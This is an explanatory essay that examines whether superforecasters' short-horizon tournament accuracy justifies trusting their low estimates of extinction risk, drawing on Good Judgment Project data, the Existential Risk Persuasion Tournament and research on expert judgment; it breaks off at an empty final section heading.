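# Whether superforecasting skill transfers to unprecedented long-horizon catastrophic risks

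## Superforecasters' record and the argument from it

Superforecasters are people whom researchers selected for their accuracy in forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community funded between 2011 and 2015, or in similar contests later. They estimated the probabilities of political and economic events, most of them due within a year, more accurately than the other volunteers. In 2022 a group of superforecasters also estimated the probability of human extinction by 2100. Their estimates were low, and lower than those of experts on the dangers in question. Whether the tournament record is a reason to believe these estimates depends on whether accuracy on short-term questions carries over to questions about extinction, on which nobody has measured it.

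### How to score a probability

A probability forecast is a number between 0% and 100% that answers a precisely worded question, such as whether Bashar al-Assad would remain president of Syria through 31 January 2012. The question resolves when the outcome becomes clear and the forecast can be scored. The forecast horizon is the time between the forecast and the resolution. A single forecast is weak evidence of skill, since an event with a true chance of 70% fails to happen three times in ten, so a track record has to be an average over many questions.

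The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not, while one who always says 50% scores 0.25 either way. The tournaments used an older version that adds up the squared errors on all the possible answers. On a yes/no question this doubles the scores, to 0.02, 1.62 and 0.5 in these examples. All the tournament scores below use this scale of 0 to 2.

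Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by stating the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes the chance is *p* but states *q* expects a score of *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *q* equals *p*. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper.

The logarithmic score, also proper, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 90% scores 0.11 if the event occurs and 2.30 if it does not. The logarithmic score distinguishes between very small probabilities much more than the Brier score does. If an event happens after one forecaster said 1% and another said 0.1%, their Brier scores on the simple scale are 0.980 and 0.998, while their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. A forecaster who said 0% gets an infinite logarithmic penalty.

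An average score mixes two separate abilities. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies: of the events to which a forecaster gives 10%, about one in ten should happen. Discrimination is giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not. (Much of the literature calls this second ability "resolution", a word kept here for the settling of a question.) Take 100 questions of which 30 turn out yes. A forecaster who says 30% to every one of them has perfect calibration and no discrimination at all. Another says 50% to half the questions, of which 25 happen, and 10% to the other half, of which 5 happen. Her calibration is just as good, but she has also told likely from unlikely. The Brier score splits accordingly:

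Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + variability

Variability is the base rate (how often the event happens in the whole set) multiplied by one minus the base rate. Here it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which is the first forecaster's whole score on the simple scale. The second forecaster's score is 0.17, because 0.04 is subtracted for discrimination.

### The Good Judgment Project

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) traces the tournaments to a National Academy of Sciences report that urged the intelligence agencies to track the accuracy of their analysts' forecasts. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the agencies' research funder, responded with a contest among five university teams. Earlier evidence was discouraging. A 2005 study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock had found that political professionals, forecasting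 up to five years ahead, often struggled to beat simple statistical rules or even chance. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led one of the five teams, the Good Judgment Project at the University of Pennsylvania. IARPA stopped funding the other four after the second year, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*.

The project recruited volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree and gave them about two hours of psychological and political tests. It randomly assigned them to work alone or in teams, with or without a training module of about 45 minutes (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). The module on probability taught people to look for a reference class (a set of comparable past cases) and start from its base rate, to average several estimates where they had them, and to watch for overconfidence. Both training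 and teamwork improved accuracy.

After the first year the researchers took the top five performers from each of twelve experimental conditions, roughly the best 2%, and put these 60 people into five teams of their own. They called them superforecasters. If the first year's success had been luck, the group should have slid back towards the average in the second. It did not. The average Brier scores for the second year, by the stage at which people made their forecasts, were:

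| Group | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, calculates that a forecaster who always says 80% and is right 80% of the time scores 0.32, and one who always says 93% and is right 93% of the time scores 0.13. Guessing evenly among the answers would have scored 0.53.

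Some of the superforecasters' lead came from effort: they made 7.8 forecasts per question on average, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams, and frequent updating helps a great deal when news arrives weekly. But they were already well ahead in the first week, before most of that news had arrived. It is harder to separate the effect of talent from that of teamwork, because the researchers put the top performers into elite teams and kept no comparable group working alone. Individual membership also changed more than the steady averages suggest. Kokotajlo, drawing on Tetlock and Gardner's book *Superforecasting*, reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next.

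Superforecasters were better calibrated than trained forecasters in ordinary teams, but much of their advantage was in discrimination, the ability to distinguish events that will happen from those that won't. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers use curves they describe as rough approximations to estimate the difference in false alarms. To catch half of the events that happen, a superforecaster would raise a false alarm on 16% of those that don't, compared with 31% for an ordinary forecaster.

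The most famous margins belong to the project as a whole. Its official entries pooled the volunteers' forecasts, giving more weight to people with good records and less to old forecasts. A final step could push the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%, on the reasoning that a crowd collectively has more information than its average reflects. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes the method in detail. Kokotajlo collects the results from Tetlock's book and talks: the project beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, rival university teams by 30% to 70%, and a prediction market of professional analysts with access to classified information by 25% to 30%. These percentages appear to be reductions in the Brier score. Tetlock and colleagues give a range of 25% to 70% for all three comparisons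 over four years and more than 400 questions. The margin over the analysts is impressive, but it compares an algorithm that pooled a large crowd's forecasts with a prediction market, so writers who report it as "superforecasters beat the CIA by 30%" misdescribe both sides.

IARPA deliberately limited the range of questions in its tournaments. Questions stayed open for a little over three months on average, and the longest for 418 days. The question writers also aimed for events that they judged in advance to be between 10% and 90% likely, because the purpose was to tell good forecasters from bad ones, and a question that everybody gets right doesn't help with that. As an example of a question too easy to include, Tetlock and colleagues give whether more than 100 million people will die in a nuclear war tomorrow. The tournaments therefore left out nearly every question that resembles the ones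 about catastrophe. In 2022, Tetlock and colleagues wrote that nobody had ever tested whether their methods of selection and training produce teams that can handle such risks.

The volunteers' confident forecasts were also their worst. Mellers and colleagues found in the 2014 study that calibration was good overall, but that when forecasters said 100% in the first fifth of the period a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time, mostly because they then failed to update.

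### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The low numbers come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit the subject badly, since feedback is slow and good proxies for the distant outcome are hard to find. The XPT therefore also rewarded participants for persuasive arguments and for predicting one another's forecasts. In *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander described the hope that experts would bring knowledge, superforecasters would bring skill at prediction, and the two groups would converge. But four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability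 forecasts of existential risk*. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within a few years, and extinction as a fall to about 5,000 people or fewer. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of catastrophe and a 1% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median expert gave 20% and 6%. The gap was proportionally wider for extinction from AI, which superforecasters put at 0.38% and AI experts at 3%, according to *The Economist*, quoted in Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups performed about equally well on the 38 short-run questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

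### The argument from the record

People who cite the 1% or the 0.38% as the sober estimate usually support it only by saying that superforecasters have a proven record. Inferring either number from that record requires at least six premises, listed here with the reasons their defenders could give.

1. The skill is a general way of reasoning, and does not consist in knowledge of particular subjects. Mellers and colleagues sorted the tournament questions by region, by form of answer and by length, and found that people who did well on one sort tended to do well on the others. A single underlying factor accounted for a large part of the variation. Kokotajlo concludes that the project's best practices look like "general truth-finding skills", useful beyond geopolitics and the near term.

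2. The skill survives longer horizons. From 2022 to 2100 is 78 years, nearly seventy times as long as the longest-running question in the first two years of the tournament. Defenders can point out that superforecasters lose accuracy slowly within the range tested: looking 300 days ahead, they were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead.

3. The skill extends to rare events. The question writers aimed for nothing below 10%, and 0.38% is about one twenty-sixth of that. The premise is that a person who can tell a 20% event from a 40% event can also tell a one-in-a-thousand event from a one-in-thirty event.

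4. The tiny numbers people state express real judgments. When a forecaster writes 0.4%, she has to mean something that would have stopped her from writing 0.04% or 4%. There is evidence of this kind of precision in the middle of the scale. Mellers and colleagues, in the 2019 chapter, describe a test in which rounding superforecasters' answers to the nearest ten percentage points made them less accurate, so the finer distinctions carried information.

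5. A yes/no probability is the right thing to ask for. The tournaments dealt mostly in events that either happen or do not, and the XPT put extinction in the same form. Anyone who bases a decision on the answer takes it that the chance of crossing a fixed line by a fixed date is what matters, and that little is lost by not asking how the possible death tolls are spread out on either side of the line.

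6. The habits behind the record suit unprecedented technology. Above all these are trust in base rates and a status-quo prior, the presumption that present conditions will continue unless strong evidence says otherwise. Of the principles in the project's training, only the use of comparison classes went with significantly better forecasts, by Kokotajlo's account.

A question from September 2011 illustrates the habits in the sixth premise. It asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at roughly 20%, the share of past four-month periods with such a death, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without incident. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which was enough to settle the question. Trained teams averaged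 1.44 on it, worse than untrained people working alone. One bad result doesn't discredit a method that performs better across 199 questions. For extinction, though, forecasters have no such record of past periods to count and must decide which cases are comparable.

If all six premises hold, someone without special knowledge should take about 1% as the best available estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100, take 0.38% for extinction from AI, and side with the superforecasters where the experts disagree with them. This last step also assumes that the experts' knowledge does not make their forecasts on these questions at least as reliable, which the superforecasters' record on other questions cannot establish by itself.

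The consequences depend on which premise fails. If the second or third is false, the record provides no evidence about forecasts of distant or rare events, and the 0.38% has to be judged by the reasons the forecasters gave for it. If the fourth is false, superforecasters might still rank the dangers correctly, but the sizes of their numbers would mean little. If the fifth is false, the probability could be accurate and still be a poor guide to how much to spend on prevention. If the sixth is false, a habit of expecting continuity would make estimates for new technology too low, though it might not distort estimates for nuclear war, where there are decades of history to go on. Any of these failures would remove the record as a reason for preferring 1%, but none would show that the experts' 6% is right.

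If the first premise holds but the others hold only near the range the tournaments tested, a weaker conclusion still follows. Superforecasters are then good people to ask about nearer and likelier events that bear on a catastrophe, but their extinction estimates are the opinions of careful generalists, and their tournament record gives no further reason to trust those estimates. Tetlock and colleagues claim roughly this much for the programme. They argue that better forecasts of small clashes in the South China Sea are worth having, partly because such clashes may be early warnings of a much larger war.

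## Feedback and the conditions for trustworthy judgment

The first premise in the argument from the record was that superforecasters have a general way of reasoning that works on any subject. Its plausibility depends partly on how people acquire good judgment. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that such expertise exists but emerges only under particular conditions. The best-known statement of those conditions comes from two psychologists who had expected to disagree about them.

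### When intuition deserves trust

Gary Klein studied professionals whose quick judgments were good. He found that fire commanders usually didn't compare options. They thought of one course of action, imagined carrying it out, and went ahead if it seemed to work. Daniel Kahneman studied how intuition fails, and one of his earliest examples was his own work assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure that he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

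Kahneman and Klein reported in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that they mostly agreed about when intuition can be trusted. Both treat intuition as recognition, in which a cue calls up a pattern from memory and the pattern supplies the answer. Experienced neonatal intensive care nurses, for example, can detect a dangerous infection before the blood test turns positive. Such recognition is reliable under two conditions. The environment must be regular, with stable relationships between observable cues and what happens next, and people must be able to learn those relationships through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. A regular environment can still involve a lot of luck. In poker, skilled players lose many hands but get better at finding favourable bets.

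Confidence is a poor guide to whether someone meets these conditions. People tend to feel confident when their information is consistent, even if it is poor, so a few weak reports that repeat one another can produce a very firm opinion. Kahneman and Klein therefore recommend ignoring how sure a judge feels and examining the environment and the judge's history of learning in it. By that standard, neither group in the XPT becomes more trustworthy because it held to its view through four months of discussion.

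Professionals can also be skilled at some of their tasks but not others, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature and rain better than hail. Kahneman was especially interested in finance professionals and intelligence analysts, who get ample feedback on their short-term judgments but also make long-term ones, where feedback is late, sparse and ambiguous. He thought this was likely to make them overconfident. A superforecaster who moves from three-month questions to questions about the year 2100 is in much the same position.

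### Kind and wicked environments

Plentiful feedback can still teach the wrong lesson. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of a New York physician in the early twentieth century who was famous for spotting typhoid before other symptoms appeared. He felt patients' tongues, and he was invariably right because his hands carried the infection from one patient to the next. Robin Hogarth calls such an environment wicked, meaning that its feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In a kind environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful.

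The 2015 paper sharpens the distinction by separating the setting where people learn from the setting where they apply what they learned. An environment is kind when the two match, apart from random noise. A personnel manager who hires only applicants scoring above 10 on a test sees how the high scorers perform but never finds out how the low scorers would have done, so she can't tell from her records whether the cut-off is sensible. Hogarth and colleagues treat predictions beyond the range of past data as the same kind of mismatch. They add that a larger sample might not help when the mismatch is systematic, and that people tend to assume a match by default.

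The tournaments have the same gap as the manager's records, though Hogarth and colleagues do not discuss extinction. The tournament questions left out rare and distant events, so superforecasters got almost no feedback on anything resembling a 0.38% event decades away. Another hundred questions of the same kind would not provide that feedback.

### From tomorrow's rain to extinction

Weather forecasting meets both conditions. Meteorologists learn within a day or so whether it rained, and they get this feedback for years. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) lists meteorologists, professional bridge players and racetrack bookmakers as well calibrated in their own fields. Firefighting meets the conditions most of the time, since a building about to collapse usually gives signs and an experienced commander has seen many fires. Kahneman and Klein's exception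 is a skyscraper fire in which the heat shielding of the structural supports is unexpectedly damaged, because commanders have had no opportunity to learn from such fires.

Kahneman and Klein (2009) argue that long-term political forecasting fails because the environment has practically no regularity to learn. They rely on Tetlock's 2005 study, in which experts did no better than newspaper readers at such forecasts, and conclude that "the task is simply impossible". They also ask how the twentieth century might have gone if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. Their conclusion is stronger than the evidence. If experts fail to beat novices, that shows their experience didn't help, but some other approach might still work. In 2011, forecasting tournaments began to show that politics is fairly predictable over a few months. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock,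 Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the Good Judgment Project's forecasters were about as free of overconfidence as weather forecasters. At these short horizons, then, superforecasters had regularities they could use and were scored often.

Extinction provides no usable feedback. If it happens, nobody is left to score the forecast. If humanity reaches 2100, the survivors will learn very little about who was right. A forecaster who put the risk at 1% gave survival a 99% chance, and one who put it at 6% gave survival a 94% chance, so survival favours the first by a ratio of only 1.05 to 1. Forecasters also have no earlier human extinctions to practise on. If the XPT estimates were intuitions in Kahneman and Klein's sense, there would be no reason to trust them. This applies equally to the experts, whose feedback comes from laboratory results and policy work, never from extinction itself.

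### Method or intuition?

Superforecasters, though, usually follow explicit steps rather than intuition in this sense. They look for a comparison class, break the question into parts, average several estimates and revise them as news arrives. Other people can inspect each step. An explicit method can also work on cases that nobody has practised, as long division works on numbers that nobody has divided before.

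Kahneman and Klein partly support this view. Where cues are weak, simple statistical formulas often beat professionals, largely because a formula treats the same evidence the same way every time. They cite a review of 136 comparisons, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, in which the formulas did better in 63, the professionals did better in 8, and the rest showed no difference. A forecaster who always starts from a base rate gets some of the same benefit. But Kahneman and Klein also list conditions for using a formula, including a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases and a low chance that changing conditions will make the formula obsolete. Extinction from a new technology meets all three conditions poorly, so forecasters who make their reasoning explicit still need something to check it against.

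The best evidence that people can learn the method as a set of rules is the experiment in Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*. In each of the four tournament years they compared randomly assigned groups of volunteers working alone, with and without the project's short training in probability. Average Brier scores were:

| Year | No training | Probability training | Improvement |
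|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

Because participants were randomly assigned, the training probably caused the gain. The trained group was ahead at both the beginning and the end of each season, which lasted about nine months. Volunteers who returned for another season were not significantly more accurate than newcomers, although they had been able to see their scores. In the second year, untrained veterans and untrained newcomers had the same average score, 0.39. An hour of instruction improved accuracy more than a season of scored practice did, which is hard to explain if forecasting is mainly a feel that people pick up from feedback.

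This result has limited weight for two reasons. First, people who updated their forecasts on each question more often were more accurate, so some kinds of practice may matter. Second, the gain is small compared with the superforecasters' lead. Training, frequency of updating, cognitive ability and motivation together accounted for only 10% to 20% of the variation in accuracy. The training module therefore doesn't account for most of the difference between good and bad forecasters, and some of that difference could be tacit skill that depends on feedback.

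In the fourth year, the trained forecasters could tick which of ten principles they had used. They ticked comparison classes, the only principle tied to better accuracy, in just 580 of 6,714 explanations. The principle most closely related to catastrophe, on "wildcards, accidents, and black swans", had no detectable relation to accuracy, though it would rarely have been useful on questions lasting a few months.

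### Superforecasters on unfamiliar problems

Chang and colleagues trained and tested people on the same kind of question. In the 2017 study, Mellers and colleagues instead gave superforecasters problems unrelated to forecasting world events. They ran two online surveys, the first with 173 superforecasters and the second with 67, and compared the superforecasters with less accurate tournament forecasters and with undergraduates.

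Some tasks measured whether people use words for probability consistently. Participants read statements such as "It is likely that China will seize control of Second Thomas Shoal" and gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the number the phrase meant. Superforecasters gave narrower ranges. In the first survey, their range for "almost impossible" spanned 17 percentage points, compared with 26 for ordinary forecasters and 30 for undergraduates. They also put "almost impossible" and "almost certain" further apart. The event being described influenced how all three groups interpreted the phrase to about the same degree.

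Other tasks tested whether people follow the rules of probability. In one, participants estimated the chance that a woman who tests positive in a screening programme has breast cancer. They were told that 1% of women in the programme have cancer, and that 80% of those with cancer and 9.6% of those without it test positive. Of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer and 80 of them test positive, while about 950 of the 9,900 healthy women also test positive. The answer is therefore 80 out of 1,030, or 7.8%. 40% of superforecasters got this right, compared with 18% of ordinary forecasters and 11% of undergraduates. Superforecasters did best on all five problems of this type, but those who got the answer wrong were mostly as far off as others who got it wrong. In an espionage puzzle about which information to collect, the differences between the groups were too small to be statistically significant.

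Superforecasters came first or tied for first on every task. A combined score correlated with being a superforecaster at 0.46 in one survey and 0.60 in the other, and Mellers and colleagues conclude that good judgment may be more unified than psychologists had supposed. They strengthen the case by correcting for unreliable measurement, which raises the correlations to 0.73 and 0.84. Because the correction divides each correlation by the square root of the combined score's reliability, these increases imply reliabilities of only about 0.4 and 0.5, where 1 would be perfect. The separate abilities were only loosely related, with an average correlation of 0.20.

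The comparison forecasters had received no training and had worked alone, so training and teamwork may explain part of the superforecasters' lead. This hardly matters for the first premise, because if people learned to use base rates on questions about Syria and then used them on a medical puzzle, the method carried over. The more serious limitation is that every puzzle had a known answer and supplied all the numbers needed to reach it.

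### The numbers the method needs

The cancer problem also shows what is missing when nobody supplies those numbers. In the form of odds, the calculation is:

odds after the evidence = odds before × strength of the evidence

The odds of cancer before the test are 1 to 99. A positive result is 8.3 times (80/9.6) as likely for a woman with cancer as for one without, so the odds become 8.3 to 99, which is again a probability of 7.8%. Multiplying the odds this way works on any subject, but the 8.3 comes from data on mammograms.

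Suppose two forecasters both start from a 0.1% chance of extinction from AI and then hear the same argument that advanced systems could escape human control. One multiplies the odds by 4 and arrives at 0.4%, while the other multiplies them by 30 and arrives at 2.9%. These figures are close to the XPT medians for superforecasters and AI experts, respectively. Neither forecaster has made a mistake in method, but they differ in how far they move from a base rate and how much they trust an argument of that kind. Tournament forecasters developed this judgment on weekly news about elections, ceasefires and missile tests. Tetlock and colleagues found in 2014 that even there, reacting too little to news was a bigger source of error than reacting too much.

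Experiments suggest that calibration adjustments learned on one task transfer less well than general methods of judgment. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 probability judgments, with detailed feedback after each session. Participants improved a great deal, nearly all of it after the first round of feedback, but the improvement carried over only modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* reports a more encouraging result, that under 30 minutes of general training slightly improved business students' forecasts of college football games. The researchers urge caution because the effect was modest, and football produces weekly results that people forecasting extinction don't have.

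Theory also gives reason to doubt that superforecasting skill transfers to these risks. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, show that forecasters who learn each outcome before making the next forecast can always expect themselves to be well calibrated. Without that feedback, forecasters who regard a set of events as interchangeable can expect to be well calibrated on them only if they also regard the events as independent. Forecasters of catastrophes don't get this feedback, and the risks are hardly independent, since a great-power war could make an engineered pandemic or a reckless AI race more likely.

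The first premise therefore holds for the method but is unproven for the tuning. When superforecasters assess an unfamiliar danger, they will probably neglect base rates less often than other people and combine probabilities with fewer errors, which is a good reason to read their arguments. But their Brier scores measured method and tuning together, on questions where both had been tested, and tuning alone can account for the difference between 0.4% and 3%.

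## Generalist forecasters and domain experts on technical questions

A virologist or machine-learning researcher might know how much an argument in their field should change a forecast. Tournaments can test whether such knowledge improves accuracy. The best-known result suggests that it hardly matters, since amateurs with internet access supposedly beat professional intelligence analysts by 30%.

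### The claim about intelligence analysts

The figure became public in November 2013, when the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters in IARPA's tournament did about 30% better than analysts who could read intercepts and other secret data. Articles such as Government Executive's *Predicting the Future May Be Easier Than You Think* (2016) later presented it as an established fact. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, who run the research consultancy Arb, looked for its origin while reviewing the evidence for *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022) and found only one supporting study, an unpublished paper by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and colleagues.

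Goldstein and colleagues compared the Good Judgment Project with a prediction market that the intelligence agencies ran for their own staff. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the crowd's probability. The analysts traded with points instead of money. On 139 questions between autumn 2013 and early summer 2014, the project's best method had an average Brier score of 0.15, which was 34.7% lower than the analysts' market's score of 0.23. Ignatius can't have relied on this result, because fewer than a fifth of the questions had closed when his column appeared. He may have seen data from an earlier year.

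The project's side of the comparison was a pool of thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, acknowledge that nobody has data comparing individual superforecasters with individual analysts. They instead compare the two groups indirectly, noting that in the following year a market made up only of superforecasters did about as well as the pooling method that had beaten the analysts. This combines results from two different years, and the lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't prove that the market and the pooling method were equally accurate. Researchers have been less careful in the scientific literature. Mellers and colleagues wrote in 2017 that superforecasters had beaten the analysts by roughly 30%, and Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) repeated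 the claim without the number in *Crowd prediction systems*.

The two sides also combined their forecasts differently, which can greatly affect their scores. Suppose three forecasters say 70%, 80% and 90%. A plain average gives 80%. The project's algorithm took the geometric mean of the odds (2.3, 4 and 9 to 1), which is 4.4 to 1, and raised it to a power estimated from earlier data. With a power of 2, chosen here for illustration, the odds become 19 to 1, or 95%. If the event happens, the Brier score improves from 0.08 to 0.005, although the forecasters have no new information. If it doesn't happen, the score worsens from 1.28 to 1.81, so the adjustment helps only when crowds are usually too cautious. Mellers and colleagues report that the whole algorithm beat a simple average by up to 60%.

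The project also ran its own prediction market, which allows a fairer comparison with the analysts' market. In *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), published by the think tank IFP, Leech and Yagudin put the volunteers' advantage in that comparison at 10%, which was not statistically significant. The unadjusted average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market. Leech and Yagudin conclude that the pooling method explains part of the well-known gap, and that the analysts might have closed much of it with the same algorithm.

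That conclusion is plausible, but Atanasov and colleagues give a reason for caution. Using several years of the project's data, they found that markets and team-based polls were about equally accurate. Small groups of elite forecasters beat ordinary crowds three times their size under either system, so who took part mattered more than which system they used. If markets and polls usually perform alike, using a market might not have hurt the analysts' accuracy much, though it could have if too few of them traded. Commenters on the 2022 review suggested other causes, such as the gift cards volunteers received or a tendency among analysts to trust information more because it is secret. The available data can't separate these explanations.

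The comparison was also a weak test of expertise, because intelligence analysts specialise and the questions ranged across the world. In a comment on the review, Christian Ruhl pointed out that an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble. Even if the volunteers had clearly won, the result would have been little evidence of how they compare with specialists on the specialists' own subjects.

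### When experts and generalists answer the same questions

Leech and Yagudin found few studies that did better. They were 99% confident that skilled forecasters beat the general public and 95% confident that they beat simple statistical models, but gave no figure for the comparison with experts. In some studies the experts had goals other than accuracy, and in others there were too few experts to form a good crowd. The study they rated best found that forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well.

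A search for studies comparing a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts found only one, an unpublished extension of a project that the forecasting company Hypermind ran with Johns Hopkins University. On its 217 questions about infectious disease, experienced forecasters were about 3% more accurate than the experts, and people who were both did best. The experts had volunteered to make forecasts, so they may have been better at it than their colleagues, in which case 3% understates the generalists' usual advantage.

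Leech found that the "dilettantes" in the main experiment of Tetlock's 2005 study were also experts with doctorates, forecasting outside their own area. Undergraduates did far worse than both the dilettantes and the specialists. The study is therefore evidence that specialists in a region forecast it little better than specialists in other regions do. People often cite it as proof that generalists match experts, but it doesn't show that an intelligent outsider can do without a political education.

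### Scientists' forecasts of scientific results

Research results are a more demanding test because they depend on technical detail and the people who know most about an experiment are easy to identify. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022), Benjamin, Hey and colleagues asked 740 lead investigators for the probability that their own trial would succeed on its main outcome, recruit enough patients and finish on time. On the main outcome, their average Brier score was 0.25 on the simple scale, no better than saying 50% every time. They did worse than that on recruitment and timing. Their probabilities were too high, but they had some ability to tell the trials that would succeed from those that wouldn't.

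Researchers are also too optimistic about other people's work. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* (2017), Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman asked cancer researchers to forecast whether other laboratories could repeat six published experiments. On average, they gave a 75% chance of another statistically significant result. None of the five replications with results available by then produced one. Researchers with more highly cited work were more accurate, but those who knew most about the specific topic were less accurate. Five results are too few to establish a general rule, but they do show that knowing a subject well doesn't guarantee good forecasts about it.

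In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (2015), Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues had researchers trade on whether 41 psychology findings would replicate. The market prices were on the right side of 50% for 71% of the findings, while a survey of the same researchers before trading was right for 58%. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully* (2020), Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers gave plain descriptions of 27 studies to 233 people without a doctorate in psychology. The participants were right 59% of the time, rising to 67% for those who were also told how strong the original evidence was. The two sets of studies differ, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. Still, much of what people need for this task seems to be a sense of which claims are too surprising to be true, plus one statistic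 about the strength of the evidence, which can be explained to them.

The largest test concerns trends in society. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Igor Grossmann and colleagues, 2023) reports a study begun in 2020, in which 86 teams of social scientists received past data on subjects such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias, and made monthly forecasts for the next year. On average the teams were no more accurate than simple statistical models, such as a straight line through the past data, or than the combined guesses of 802 members of the public. Among the experts, those who relied on data did best, with or without a theory of the subject. Teams with research experience in the particular subject were also more accurate than other teams, though by less than one might expect professionals to outperform the public. R-bloggers'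 *Telling the future is hard* (2023) therefore goes too far when it infers from the success of the teams that relied on data that forecasters needn't think very hard about the social phenomena behind the numbers.

### Facts, mechanisms and probabilities

These results look contradictory partly because "expertise" can mean different things. An expert may know facts that others don't, understand the mechanism that produces an outcome, or be good at turning what they know into a probability.

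Knowing the facts helps a forecaster most when they are hard to get. In early December 2021, US intelligence called the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine notable, and later called it very high. As IFP recounts, users of the public forecasting site Metaculus didn't put the chance above 50% until mid-February. On 18 February, six days before the invasion, they gave only a 15% chance that Russian troops would enter Kyiv. On most tournament questions, by contrast, a diligent reader could find the important facts in the news. Superforecasters were diligent readers, and their success depended on knowledge as well as method. The project's more accurate forecasters scored higher on tests of both political knowledge and reasoning.

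Understanding the mechanism matters most when past cases are few or conditions have changed. A geologist can say which features of a building will matter in an earthquake, even if no building quite like it has been through one. Leech and Yagudin suspect that mechanism also matters this much in machine learning, since anyone forecasting what a larger model will be able to do has to understand how abilities grow with size. For lack of data, they are only 40% confident that expertise brings large gains in such fields. They add that in research mathematics, people without deep training probably wouldn't understand the question.

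Researchers selected superforecasters for the third ability, which clever specialists may lack. One study of intelligence reports shows how much it can affect what looks like a measure of expertise. Since the reports expressed likelihood in words, five analysts who hadn't written them estimated the probabilities they implied. The study found that the agencies' prediction market was more accurate than these estimates, but *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market* (Mandel, 2019) disputes that conclusion. The readers' average Brier scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, and those who did well with the reports were almost exactly those whose own forecasts were accurate. With only five readers this is suggestive at best, but the scores may have measured the readers' skill more than the reports' accuracy.

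The clinical investigators knew the facts and understood the mechanism but lacked skill in estimating probabilities. Experts like them can improve quickly, given how much a short course in probability helped the tournament volunteers. A superforecaster can learn facts quickly too, but probably can't acquire a working understanding of virology or machine learning during a tournament. This may be why people with both kinds of skill did best on the disease questions.

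### Who becomes an expert on a catastrophe

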